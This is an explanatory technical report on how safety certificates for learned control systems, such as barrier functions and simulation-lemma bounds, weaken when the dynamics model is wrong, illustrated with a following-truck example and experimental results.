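# Safety certificates for learned control systems when the model is wrong

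## What does a safety certificate promise, and what does it assume?

A safety certificate is a checkable mathematical object or argument showing that a system stays out of danger, given stated assumptions. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines by measuring their behaviour and adjusting their inputs. Engineers have built certificates for cars, drones, aircraft and walking robots. The certificate is usually a function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) requires that the function's properties, if they hold, prove safety, and notes that the word "certificate" does not imply that those properties can be checked quickly.

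Most certificates also contain a model, a set of equations that describe how the system moves. The proof applies to those equations, but people care about whether the machine is safe.

### A vehicle that must keep its distance

Take a truck following a car on a straight road. The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: the gap D in metres, the truck's speed v and the car's speed w, both in metres per second. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, used these three numbers for a real truck. The action is whatever the truck can choose, here its acceleration a, and the controller is the rule that picks an action in each state. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state. With steps of a tenth of a second they read:

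next D = D + 0.1 (w − v)
next v = v + 0.1 a

The safe set is the set of states the system must never leave. For a following car, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) uses the drivers' rule of "half the speedometer", which requires the gap in metres to be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second, or 36 metres at 20 m/s.

A state can be acceptable now and still lead to an unavoidable failure. A truck doing 20 m/s five metres behind a stationary car has not hit it yet, but cannot stop in time. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains all the states that are acceptable at the moment, from a smaller safe set within it, where some sequence of actions can keep the system for the whole period. In their example of a small car on a race track, the safe set shrinks away from the walls as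 speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. The 1.8-second rule has the same problem. A vehicle approaching a stationary car at 20 m/s must brake at about 11 m/s² to stay on the edge of the set, which is more than road tyres can usually provide. Alan and colleagues made the required gap depend on the speeds of both vehicles. With their parameters, it is about 21.5 metres when both travel at 16 m/s and 27.3 metres when the one in front has stopped. The simpler rule is good enough for illustration as long as the car ahead keeps moving.

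### The barrier function

A barrier function h turns the safe set into a single number. It is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and for the truck h = D − 1.8v will do: the metres to spare. The function certifies safety if every state in the safe set has an available action with

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state), where 0 < γ ≤ 1,

and the controller always picks such an action. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the condition in this form. The constant γ limits how fast the system may use up its margin. With γ = 0.1, a truck with 10 metres to spare must still have 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. With γ = 1 it may spend all ten at once. The proof that h never goes negative takes two lines, as Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) show in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled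 Delays*. Write x₀, x₁, x₂ for the successive states:

h(x₂) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x₁) ≥ (1 − γ)² h(x₀), and so on for later steps;
hence h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏ h(x₀) ≥ 0 for every k, provided that h(x₀) ≥ 0.

Barrier functions are useful because they let us check single steps instead of every possible future. Much of the literature uses continuous time, where the condition limits how fast the barrier function h may fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the boundary.

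Finding h is the hard part. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) proves that a barrier function exists exactly when the system can never leave the set. In practice, people search only a limited class of functions, such as polynomials or neural networks of a certain size. If the search fails, the system may or may not be safe, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*.

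Once an engineer has h, a safety filter can use it to enforce the barrier condition. The filter takes the action that another controller proposes and changes it only as much as the condition requires. Suppose the truck travels at 20 m/s, the car at 15 m/s, and the gap is 37.4 metres, so h = 1.4. A cruise controller proposes to hold speed. With γ = 0.1, the next value of h must be at least 1.26, and under the dynamics above the truck must brake at 2 m/s² or harder to achieve that. The filter therefore replaces "hold speed" with braking at exactly 2 m/s².

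An older kind of certificate, the Lyapunov function, certifies stability. It is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, compare it to a generalised energy, because a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. A stable system isn't necessarily safe. Alan and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum whose controller reliably brings it upright but lets it swing out of the safe set on the way. A system can also stay safe without reaching its target state. For example, a truck parked far behind all other traffic satisfies its barrier condition forever but never reaches its cruising speed.

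### What "learned" means

The word covers three different things, and a system can contain all of them.

The controller may be learned, typically a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. This is the easy case for certification because a safety filter needs from the network only its proposed action.

The dynamics model may be learned from recorded data. Samari and colleagues call this the indirect route to a certificate and say that the mismatch between the fitted model and the true system remains hard to quantify. A direct route derives the certificate from the data without fitting a model first.

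The certificate itself may also be learned. In the methods that Dawson and colleagues survey, h is a neural network, and training penalises it at sampled states where the barrier condition fails. Meeting the condition at the samples doesn't prove that it holds between them, so a learned certificate needs a separate check. For a simulated race car, Wang and colleagues started a million trajectories at random states inside the learned safe set and ran each for two seconds. From these runs they concluded, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that at most 1 per cent of the set is unsafe. This is a strong check of h against the simulator, but it doesn't show whether the simulator matches a real car.

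A certificate can also fail when the model is perfect. In a simpler simulation by the same group, the car followed exactly the equations used in the design, but one hand-designed barrier function still let it crash in 32 of 100 trials. The function accounted only for the track boundary and ignored the car's other limits. Better checking can catch a faulty proof like this one, but a wrong model can make a certificate fail even when its proof is correct.

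### When the next state is random

So far each state and action led to one next state, but wind, wet roads and other drivers make the outcome uncertain. The usual framework for such uncertainty is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, a starting distribution, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. If the truck's state is "gap 37.4, speeds 20 and 15" and its action is "brake at 2", the kernel would give a probability distribution over the gaps and speeds a tenth of a second later. A controller in this setting is usually called a policy.

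The framework includes the Markov assumption, a strong assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A certificate for such a process normally puts an upper bound, such as one in a thousand, on the probability that the process leaves the safe set within N steps, where N is called the horizon.

Small errors in a kernel can reverse a decision. Grand-Clément gives an example with a starting state, a good state and a bad state. One action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and both states lead back to the start. If somebody estimates p at 0.6 but it is actually 0.4, the policy that looks best is the worst.

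### The "if" in every certificate

All of these certificates are conditional statements. If the real system behaves as the nominal model does (the model of the dynamics used to compute the certificate), then the system stays in the safe set over the horizon, or leaves it with at most the stated probability. The proof establishes this conditional but not its premise, which somebody has to defend with measurements. Proposals to justify advanced AI systems by proofs about a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect the world outside it, have the same form.

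In the earlier example, the truck has 1.4 metres to spare, the filter orders braking at 2 m/s², and the nominal model predicts h = 1.26 one step later. If the real brakes take three steps to respond, the truck rolls on at 20 m/s and the gap closes by half a metre per step, so h falls to 0.9, 0.4 and then −0.1. After three tenths of a second the truck is outside its safe set. The filter worked as designed at every step and the theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this truck because the brakes do not behave as the nominal model assumes.

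When one of a certificate's assumptions is false, the certificate no longer gives a reason to think the system is safe, but the system may still be safe. If the truck had started with 10 metres to spare, the same delay would have done no harm.

One natural response is to assume only that the model's error stays within a given bound, rather than that the model is right. Engineers then add a robustness margin, which is slack in the safety condition that covers errors up to that bound. The guarantee still depends on an assumption that could be false. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) explains why the bound is hard to choose. If it is too large, the safe set becomes so small that the robot can hardly do its task, but if it is too small, the computed safe set may not hold in practice and every guarantee can lapse.

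### Ways for a model to be wrong

Model misspecification, which roboticists call the reality gap, is any difference between the nominal model and the real system. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of sources of it, which this report groups into five kinds.

The mildest model error is a wrong parameter, where the equations have the right form but a number in them is off. If a truck is modelled at 8 tonnes but weighs 12 with its load, the same brake force produces two thirds of the expected deceleration. More data usually helps with this kind of error.

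A model can also have unmodelled dynamics, meaning that its equations leave out a mechanism. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between wrong parameters and a missing mechanism. The standard example is actuator delay, which can't be added to a model by changing its mass or friction values. This delay caused the barrier filter to fail on Alan and colleagues' real truck.

The third kind is a wrong noise distribution. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators often treat randomness as independent bell-curve noise, which leaves out the way real disturbances cluster. If 5 per cent of steps are icy and each step is independent, the probability that ten consecutive steps are all icy is about 10⁻¹³. If the same share of icy steps comes in patches a hundred steps long, the probability is about 4.5 per cent.

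A missing variable is worse, because it breaks the Markov assumption. The torque of an electric motor depends on battery voltage, which depends on load, temperature and age. If the state leaves out the battery, the same state and action will have different outcomes on different days, so no single transition kernel over the remaining variables can be correct on every day.

Finally, the system or its environment may change after certification, as parts wear, materials fatigue, and traffic patterns shift. Wang and colleagues observe that most certificates are computed before deployment, so a model that was accurate at the time of the proof can be wrong a year later.

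Learning complicates all five. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained in simulation can score well by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. When this happens, training steers the system towards the states where the model is least accurate, and testing the model on ordinary driving data will tend to understate its error in those states.

### Measuring the error

We need to measure how wrong the model is to calculate how much a guarantee weakens. Four measures recur in the literature. The examples for the last three assume that 1 per cent of emergency stops happen on ice in the nominal model, the real share is 3 per cent, and ice always adds 30 metres to the stopping distance.

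- A bound on prediction error is the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state. In the delayed-brake example the model predicts a speed of 19.8 m/s after one step and the real speed is 20, so the bound must be at least 0.2 m/s.
- Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.
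- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 2 per cent of the mass moves 30 metres, which makes 0.6 metres.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. From reality to the model it is 0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99), about 0.013. Swapping the two gives about 0.009, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

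The measures can give very different results for the same error. If a model predicts that the truck will stop at exactly 40 metres, but it always stops at exactly 40.5, the Wasserstein distance is half a metre, which seems harmless. Total variation is 1, its maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite because the model assigned the real outcome zero probability.

It also matters whether the model's error is measured as an average or a worst case. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics part of the reality gap as an average over the states and actions that occur in the real system, but a barrier proof needs a bound that holds at every state in the safe set. A model that is exact in 98 per cent of the situations a vehicle meets and off by 0.5 in total variation in the other 2 per cent has an average error of only 0.01, even if those 2 per cent are the emergency stops.

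None of these numbers shows whether the safety specification is wrong. *Physical AI* calls this problem an objective gap. In its example, a robot passes the success test by pushing a part to the correct depth, but the part would not hold in a real fixture. Similarly, the truck could keep a perfect distance from the car in front and still hit a cyclist alongside, because h doesn't account for cyclists. A better model of the brakes would not fix this; h has to be rewritten. From here on, we assume that the specification is correct and that only the model may be wrong.

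## How fast does a probability guarantee fail when the model is slightly wrong?

Suppose an engineer computes a failure probability on the nominal model, adds no margin, and runs the policy on a real system whose transition kernel is slightly different. The usual way to bound the error in that probability starts from the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced for reinforcement learning in 2002.

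The lemma is about the value of a policy. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the value is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1 and is unrelated to the γ in the barrier condition. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which a process reaches if every reward is 1. People also call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, because rewards much more than 100 steps away add little to the value. For a safety question, the reward can be 1 for each step before the first failure and 0 afterwards, so a lower value means less safe time.

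### The simulation lemma and its tight form

Two numbers describe the model's error. The first, ε_R, is the largest error in the expected reward in any state. The second, ε_T, measures the error in the next-state probabilities: add up the absolute differences over all possible next states, and take the state and action where this sum is largest. The sum is twice the total variation distance, so ε_T = 0.02 means a total variation distance of 0.01. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the lemma in a form that holds for every policy:

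|value on the model − real value| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The reward error grows in proportion to the effective horizon, but the transition error grows with its square. This is because the model can put some probability on the wrong next state at every step, and a wrong state can mean losing all the remaining reward. According to Luo and colleagues, this quadratic growth is why some researchers run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

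The bound is also too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the bound's proof counts a new share of the total probability as misplaced at every step, although probability that is already misplaced can't be misplaced again. With a total variation error of 1 per cent per step, the proof counts 150 per cent of the probability as misplaced after 150 steps.

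Their own proof uses the overlap between the model's distribution and the true one, which measures how much the model still gets right. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it always equals 1 minus the total variation distance. For the icy emergency stops in the previous section, it is 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.98.

1. The model and the real system start in the same state, so their overlap is 1.
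2. After t steps, some amount of probability Mₜ sits in the same states in both processes. From each of those states, the two kernels agree on at least 1 − ε_T/2 of what happens next. So the next overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)Mₜ. Probability outside the overlap may find its way back, but that only helps.
3. Repeating this gives Mₜ ≥ (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ.
4. Within the overlap, the rewards differ by at most ε_R. Outside it, the worst case is that one process earns 1 and the other earns 0. The difference in expected reward at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ.
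5. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up all the steps gives the bound:

|value on the model − real value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the error, because a two-state machine attains this one exactly. In the model, the machine works forever and earns 1 per step, so its value is 1/(1 − γ). In reality, it earns 1 − ε_R per step while it works and breaks down permanently with probability ε_T/2 at each step, so its value is (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)). The difference between these two values equals the bound.

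The table compares the two bounds when the model has the rewards right (ε_R = 0).

| γ | ε_T | Largest possible value | Old bound on the error | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 100 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

For very small errors the two bounds agree, since the old bound is the best linear approximation to the tight one. For larger errors or longer horizons, the old bound exceeds the largest possible value and so gives no information. The tight bound is always informative, but it still allows large errors. A model that is wrong by 1 per cent per step can overstate the safe time by a factor of two at an effective horizon of 100, and by a factor of eleven at 1,000.

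### A thousand steps

Certificates usually bound the probability of a failure within H steps, without discounting. The overlap argument still works if we treat failure as a state that the process never leaves, because "it has failed by step H" is then a fact about the state at step H. Write ε for the largest total variation distance between the two kernels in any state, so ε = ε_T/2. After H steps the two distributions differ by at most

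1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

and the real failure probability is at most the certified one plus this amount. The formula also covers whole trajectories, because the state can include a record of everything that has happened so far.

A machine whose model gives it a failure probability of 0.00001 at each step has about a 1 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps, according to its certificate. If the model is off by 0.001 per step and all of that error adds to the chance of failure, the real probability is 0.00101 per step. The chance of failure within 1,000 steps is then 1 − 0.99899¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 64 per cent. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, like the truck's, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds.

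The loss depends on Hε, the number of steps multiplied by the model's per-step error. While Hε is small, the guarantee falls by about Hε, so an error of 0.001 lowers it by 1 percentage point over ten steps and 9.5 over a hundred. The loss can reach 63 points when Hε is 1, and 99 when it is 5. To keep the machine's real failure probability below 2 per cent, the per-step error has to be no more than about 0.00001, which is as small as the failure rate that the certificate was about.

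It is hard to show by testing that an unmodelled failure is rare. To be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials in which it never occurs, and those trials cover only one action in one state. The tester may need fewer trials if, for example, similar states behave alike for physical reasons, but that is another assumption about the model.

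The formula describes the worst case, in which all misplaced probability goes to failure and the system never recovers. If the model confuses two equally safe states, the guarantee does not weaken. Total variation can also exaggerate harmless errors. For the truck that always stops half a metre late, ε is 1 and the bound is useless after a single step.

### Choosing a policy because it looks good on the model

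So far we have treated the policy as given. In practice, engineers search for the policy that scores best on the model, which makes the guarantee less reliable in two ways.

First, the error counts twice. The model may underestimate the value of the best policy by up to one simulation error and overestimate the value of the policy that scores highest on it by up to another. Lobel and Parr conclude that the highest-scoring policy can fall short of the best one by twice their bound, which is 99.5 out of 100 when γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02.

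*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same thing for any method that picks the option with the highest score. Suppose each score can be off by up to 0.1. An option worth 0.70 may get a score of 0.60 and an option worth 0.51 a score of 0.61, so the method picks the worse option and loses 0.19. If the options' true values differ by more than 0.2, errors of this size can't change the choice.

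The doubling applies to the comparison with the best policy. A certificate for the chosen policy is still off by at most one simulation error, but the search makes that error more likely to be large and to understate the risk. If 100 policies all actually fail in 5 per cent of runs, and a model's estimates scatter independently around that rate with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the policy that looks safest will typically have an estimate of about 2.5 per cent. The model is right on average, but choosing the lowest estimate favours policies whose failure rates it underestimates.

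A search can also steer the system into states where the model is wrong, as Aljalbout and colleagues warned, and good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) proves a version of the double bound that uses average errors instead of worst-case errors, but the averages are over the states visited by the truly best policy and by the policy that is best on the model. Usually, neither policy is the one that collected the training data.

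*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses a coverage constant, the largest factor by which any policy of interest can visit a situation more often than it appears in the data. If emergency stops make up 0.1 per cent of the recorded steps and 5 per cent of the steps under the new policy, the constant is at least 50. The bound multiplies the average error by this constant, so at 50, an average error of 0.01 counts as 0.5. If the policy visits a situation that is missing from the data, the bound gives no guarantee.

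*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that making a model more accurate cannot rule out exploitation if the search may range over a continuous family of policies. Unless two models rank all policies identically, or one of them rates all policies the same, there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. This holds even if the search considers only nearly optimal policies. The disagreement may be tiny, however, so the paper also uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive the longest horizon for which it is guaranteed to stay below a given tolerance. For a tolerance equal to one step's full reward, a total variation error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a hundred times less model error.

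### What happens in learned simulators

These are all worst-case bounds, but failure rates can also rise sharply with a real learned model. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the network from published code and trained it on recordings of walking, then trained walking policies entirely inside it. In the learned simulator, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

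The recordings explain much of this. They contain 200 seconds of walking without a fall, so the network could not learn what falling looks like. The policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a working policy. The arithmetic above makes the size of the failure less surprising. The robot takes 50 control steps per second, and over 1,000 steps an error of 0.6 per cent per step is enough to turn a failure probability of 0.2 per cent into near certainty.

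Singh's next experiment casts more doubt on validating a model by its prediction error. Singh started from the original developers' network, in which policies do learn to walk, and trained 18 copies a little further on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original did. In 13 of the copies, most of the policies trained there failed to walk. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were among those 13.

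The share of 13 in 18 isn't a general failure rate, because Singh deliberately tested copies near the point where walking breaks down, and all of them came from one network. The tests used Singh's own physics simulator and no real robot. Still, the experiment shows that better short-range prediction can accompany worse policies.

Dann and colleagues found a similar gap on standard control tasks and a way to narrow it. They fitted simulators to a million steps of experience and trained new policies only inside them. With conventional fitting, the policies failed in three of four tasks. When they used a second network to find the simulator's errors and direct data collection towards them, the policies came close to the best possible performance in all four.

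Collecting data from the situations the new policy reaches can also work. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy that was trained inside a learned model of a ten-player battle game and stopped fighting. Nothing measured inside the model revealed the problem. After the model was repeatedly retrained on the policy's newest real games, the policy won 70 per cent of its real games when playing one of the two sides. The model was still far from perfect, with characters dying too rarely by a factor of 2.4.

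This remedy has two limits. First, a policy has to run on the real system before the model is right, which is fine in a game but may be unacceptable for a truck. Second, the new data cover only the actions that the policy takes. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, give the example of a shop that keeps placing its old orders and sells out, so it doesn't learn how much a larger order would have sold. If the world changes only in ways that such data can't show, the loss from following or retraining the old model can grow with the square of the time it is in use.

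Controllers don't always exploit errors in a learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, and finds only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the controller looks only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. This fits the formula, by which an error of 1 per cent per step can shift at most 9.6 per cent of the probability over ten steps, compared with 63 per cent over a hundred. Frequent replanning helps a controller correct its course, but it doesn't shorten the period a safety claim covers, so a claim about a whole day must account for the whole day's errors.

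### Optimal controllers with no margin

In the 1970s, control engineers had reason to hope that a controller that is provably optimal on its model would tolerate small errors in that model. They had a complete theory for systems with linear equations, a quadratic cost and bell-curve (Gaussian) noise. If the controller can measure the whole state exactly, the optimal design has a guaranteed margin, so the system stays stable even if its actuators are half as strong as modelled, or many times stronger. Most real controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and the optimal design for that case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

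Doyle (1978) reported in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that these controllers have no guaranteed margins.

The proof is one example with two state variables. Let m be the real strength of the actuator divided by its modelled strength, so that m = 1 means the model is right. The designer chooses two numbers: q, the weight of deviations in the cost, and σ, the intensity of the random disturbances. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the system can be stable only if

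1 + (1 − m)df > 0, that is, m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 60, both d and f are 10, and the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 1 per cent stronger than in the model. With q = σ = 9,600, an excess of 0.01 per cent causes instability. A similar condition limits how weak the actuator may be. The tolerance shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow, yet every one of these controllers is exactly optimal for its model. Instability means that small deviations grow without limit, so the system eventually leaves any bounded safe set.

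An LQG controller may still be robust, but a proof that it is optimal gives no information about its margin, so engineers have to check each design separately. Doyle also suggested improving the margin by assuming more noise than the model contains when designing the state estimator. The controller is then no longer optimal on the model, but it may tolerate larger errors in it. Robustness margins in barrier certificates make a similar trade, as do robust Markov decision processes, which guard against a set of kernels.

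## What happens to a barrier certificate when the real dynamics differ from the model?

The probability guarantees in the previous section weaken with every step, because the model's errors in assigning probability may never be corrected. A barrier certificate can weaken much less, because the safety filter uses a new measurement of the state at every step. That measurement reflects the effects of earlier model errors, so the next action can correct some of them. If the error in each step has a known bound, the total effect is also bounded, however long the system runs.

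### Why the errors don't add up

Let e be the most by which the real value of h after one step can fall short of the model's prediction. The filter enforces the barrier condition on the prediction, so the real system satisfies a slightly weaker condition:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state) − e

Now suppose that h is currently at least −e/γ. Then

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)(−e/γ) − e = −e/γ + e − e = −e/γ.

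So h stays at or above −e/γ at every later step. With e = 0.01 m and γ = 0.1, a truck that starts in its safe set never has h below −0.1 m, however many steps it takes. By contrast, a truck following precomputed brake commands could lose a centimetre at every step and be 10 metres too close after 1,000 steps.

When h = −0.1 m, the barrier condition requires a predicted next value of at least −0.09 m, so the filter selects an action that should raise h by at least a centimetre. Model error can reduce the actual next value by at most a centimetre, so h does not fall below the floor of −0.1 m.

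The floor depends on both γ and the error. With γ = 0.01 it drops to −1 m, because the filter corrects only a hundredth of the shortfall per step. With γ = 1 it rises to −0.01 m, but then the truck may use up its whole gap in one step and need very hard braking at the boundary.

To keep h above zero, an engineer can add a robustness margin of e to the barrier condition, so that the predicted next value must be at least (1 − γ)h + e. The real system then satisfies the original condition. This is equivalent to moving the boundary of the safe set inwards by e/γ. In the example, the truck follows 10 centimetres further back and is safe again.

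This argument also requires the bound e to hold at every step and the filter to always have a suitable action available, even when h is negative. If the floor calculation assumes braking at 9 m/s² and the tyres can only achieve 6, the floor doesn't hold. Feedback also corrects only what the sensors measure. If the distance sensor always reads half a metre too much, the truck will follow half a metre too close and the computed h won't show the error.

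The error can also depend on the braking that the filter commands. In the delayed-brake example from the first section, each m/s² of braking that the truck fails to deliver lowers h by 0.18 m per step relative to the model's prediction. As h falls, the filter commands 2 m/s², then 2.28, then 2.56, and the truck delivers none of it in time. The error per step grows from 0.36 m to 0.46 m, so a bound based on the first command would already be too small at the second.

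### Errors that vanish at the boundary and errors that persist

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in continuous time. Their main observation is that the barrier condition also forces h to rise outside the safe set, where h is negative. The shortfall, −h, therefore shrinks over time and works as a Lyapunov function, so the safe set attracts any nearby state that has left it. Control engineers already knew a lot about how systems with this kind of attraction respond to errors.

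Xu and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the model error shrinks to zero as the state approaches the boundary from outside, and is small enough further out, the safe set remains invariant, meaning that a system that starts in it never leaves. This is because the model is exact at the boundary, and in the model h can't fall there. Similarly, under the discrete-time condition above, h stays non-negative if the error is never larger than (1 − γ)h. With γ = 0.1, the model could be wrong by 9 metres when h is 10 metres, as long as it is exact when h is zero.

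Few real model errors disappear near the boundary of the safe set. The error from a heavy load or a slow brake remains when a truck gets close to the car in front, which is where most emergency braking happens. For persistent errors below a certain size, Xu and colleagues prove that the system stays in a set larger than the safe set, and that this set grows with the largest error.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives an example that shows why that restriction matters. The state is a single number x, which must not exceed 2, and it changes at the rate −x + x²u, where u is the action. Doing nothing (u = 0) is provably safe, because x then decays towards zero. But if the actuator adds a constant disturbance of 1 to u and x starts at 2, x grows without limit. Solving the equation shows that it reaches infinity after about 0.69 units of time.

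The floor argument fails here because the disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect on h grows as the state moves further out and has no fixed bound e. A small actuator error therefore does not guarantee a small violation of the safe set. Either the error's effect on h must also be bounded, or the controller must correct more strongly where the disturbance has more influence.

Kolathaya and Ames take the second route and set u = −x². This adds x⁴ to the rate of change of h = 2 − x, and a disturbance of size d can subtract at most x²d. These two terms sum to at least −d²/4 for any x. The lower bound on h is then also −d²/4, so x can't exceed 2.25 when d = 1.

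### Input-to-state safety

This kind of guarantee is called input-to-state safety. A system has it if, for every disturbance up to some size δ, the state stays in an enlarged safe set where h ≥ −γ(δ). The function γ must be zero at δ = 0 and grow steadily with δ. An ordinary barrier certificate covers only δ = 0. With input-to-state safety, the guarantee weakens gradually as the model error grows, instead of lapsing at the first error.

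Kolathaya and Ames were responding to failures in earlier experiments, where small sensing errors had taken vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes and delays had made flying robots collide. Engineers usually left a little extra room, but had no way to calculate how much they needed.

The calculation is short for a controller with a constant gain. Let g be the amount by which one unit of action changes the rate of h. For the truck, g is negative, because accelerating uses up the gap. The designer takes a controller that is safe on the model and adds g/ε₀ to its action, where ε₀ is a positive constant (unrelated to the ε of the previous section). For the truck this means extra braking. If α is the continuous-time counterpart of γ, the rate at which h changes is at least

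−αh + g²/ε₀ + gd

where d is the disturbance in the action. The last two terms can be written as a square minus ε₀d²/4, so together they are never below −ε₀δ²/4. This plays the part of e, and dividing by α gives the floor:

h ≥ −ε₀δ²/(4α)

Doubling the disturbance quadruples the enlargement. The designer can shrink the enlargement by choosing a small ε₀, but the extra action g/ε₀ then becomes large even when there is no disturbance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this on a system with two state variables, α = 1 and a disturbance that varies between −3 and 3. The floor on h is −2.25 with ε₀ = 1 and −0.225 with ε₀ = 0.1. The controller with ε₀ = 0.1 kept the simulated system inside the original safe set, but it also moved the system's resting point from h = 1, where it was under the original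 controller, to h = 11.

The remedy is to let the gain vary with h. Replacing ε₀ with ε₀ exp(λh) makes the extra action strong when h is small or negative and lets it fade as h grows. A truck then brakes much harder than the model requires when it is too close, and only a little harder when it has plenty of room. With λ = 0, the gain is constant again.

### A truck that was safe only in simulation

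Alan and colleagues tested these ideas on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer. The truck received the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio and controlled its own speed, while a human steered. It had to keep the speed-dependent gap described in the first section when the vehicle ahead braked hard from 16 m/s.

They first ran two controllers in simulation, starting 27.4 metres behind the leader. An ordinary cruise controller avoided a crash but came closer to the leader than the safe gap. With the barrier filter added, the barrier function h stayed above zero throughout, as the theorem guaranteed.

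Then they ran both the cruise controller and the barrier filter on the real truck. To make the runs comparable, they fed the truck the same recording of a braking lead vehicle each time and computed h from that recording. The cruise controller violated the safe gap again, and the barrier filter consistently violated it too.

The cause was the actuator delay mentioned in the first section, which the design model ignored by assuming that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded. At worst, the commanded and actual accelerations differed by about 4 m/s². In the first section's simplified truck model, a persistent error of that size lowers h by 0.72 m per step, so the lower bound on h is −7.2 m for γ = 0.1. The real controller corrected itself about ten times more slowly (its α was 0.1 per second), so its bound would be about ten times further below zero, which left the plain filter with almost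 no protection against this error.

Alan and colleagues treated the whole mismatch as a disturbance instead of modelling the brakes in more detail. They designed for a limit of 4.5 m/s², slightly above the largest value they had measured. One attraction of input-to-state safety is that the disturbance can be an unmodelled mechanism, not just random noise, as long as its effect stays within the limit. When they replayed the recorded mismatch in the simulator, the plain filter failed there too, but the robust version stayed safe.

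They then drove the truck three times with each of nine settings of ε₀ and λ. The table lists five of these settings. The third column gives the distance the truck kept beyond the intended 25 metres while following steadily at 16 m/s.

| ε₀ | λ | Extra following distance (m) | Proved floor on h (m) | Lowest h observed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.43 | −40.5 | 22.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.69 | −202.5 | 1.02 |
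| 5 | 0 | 3.54 | −253.13 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.70 | −4.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 | −3.80 | −1.27 |

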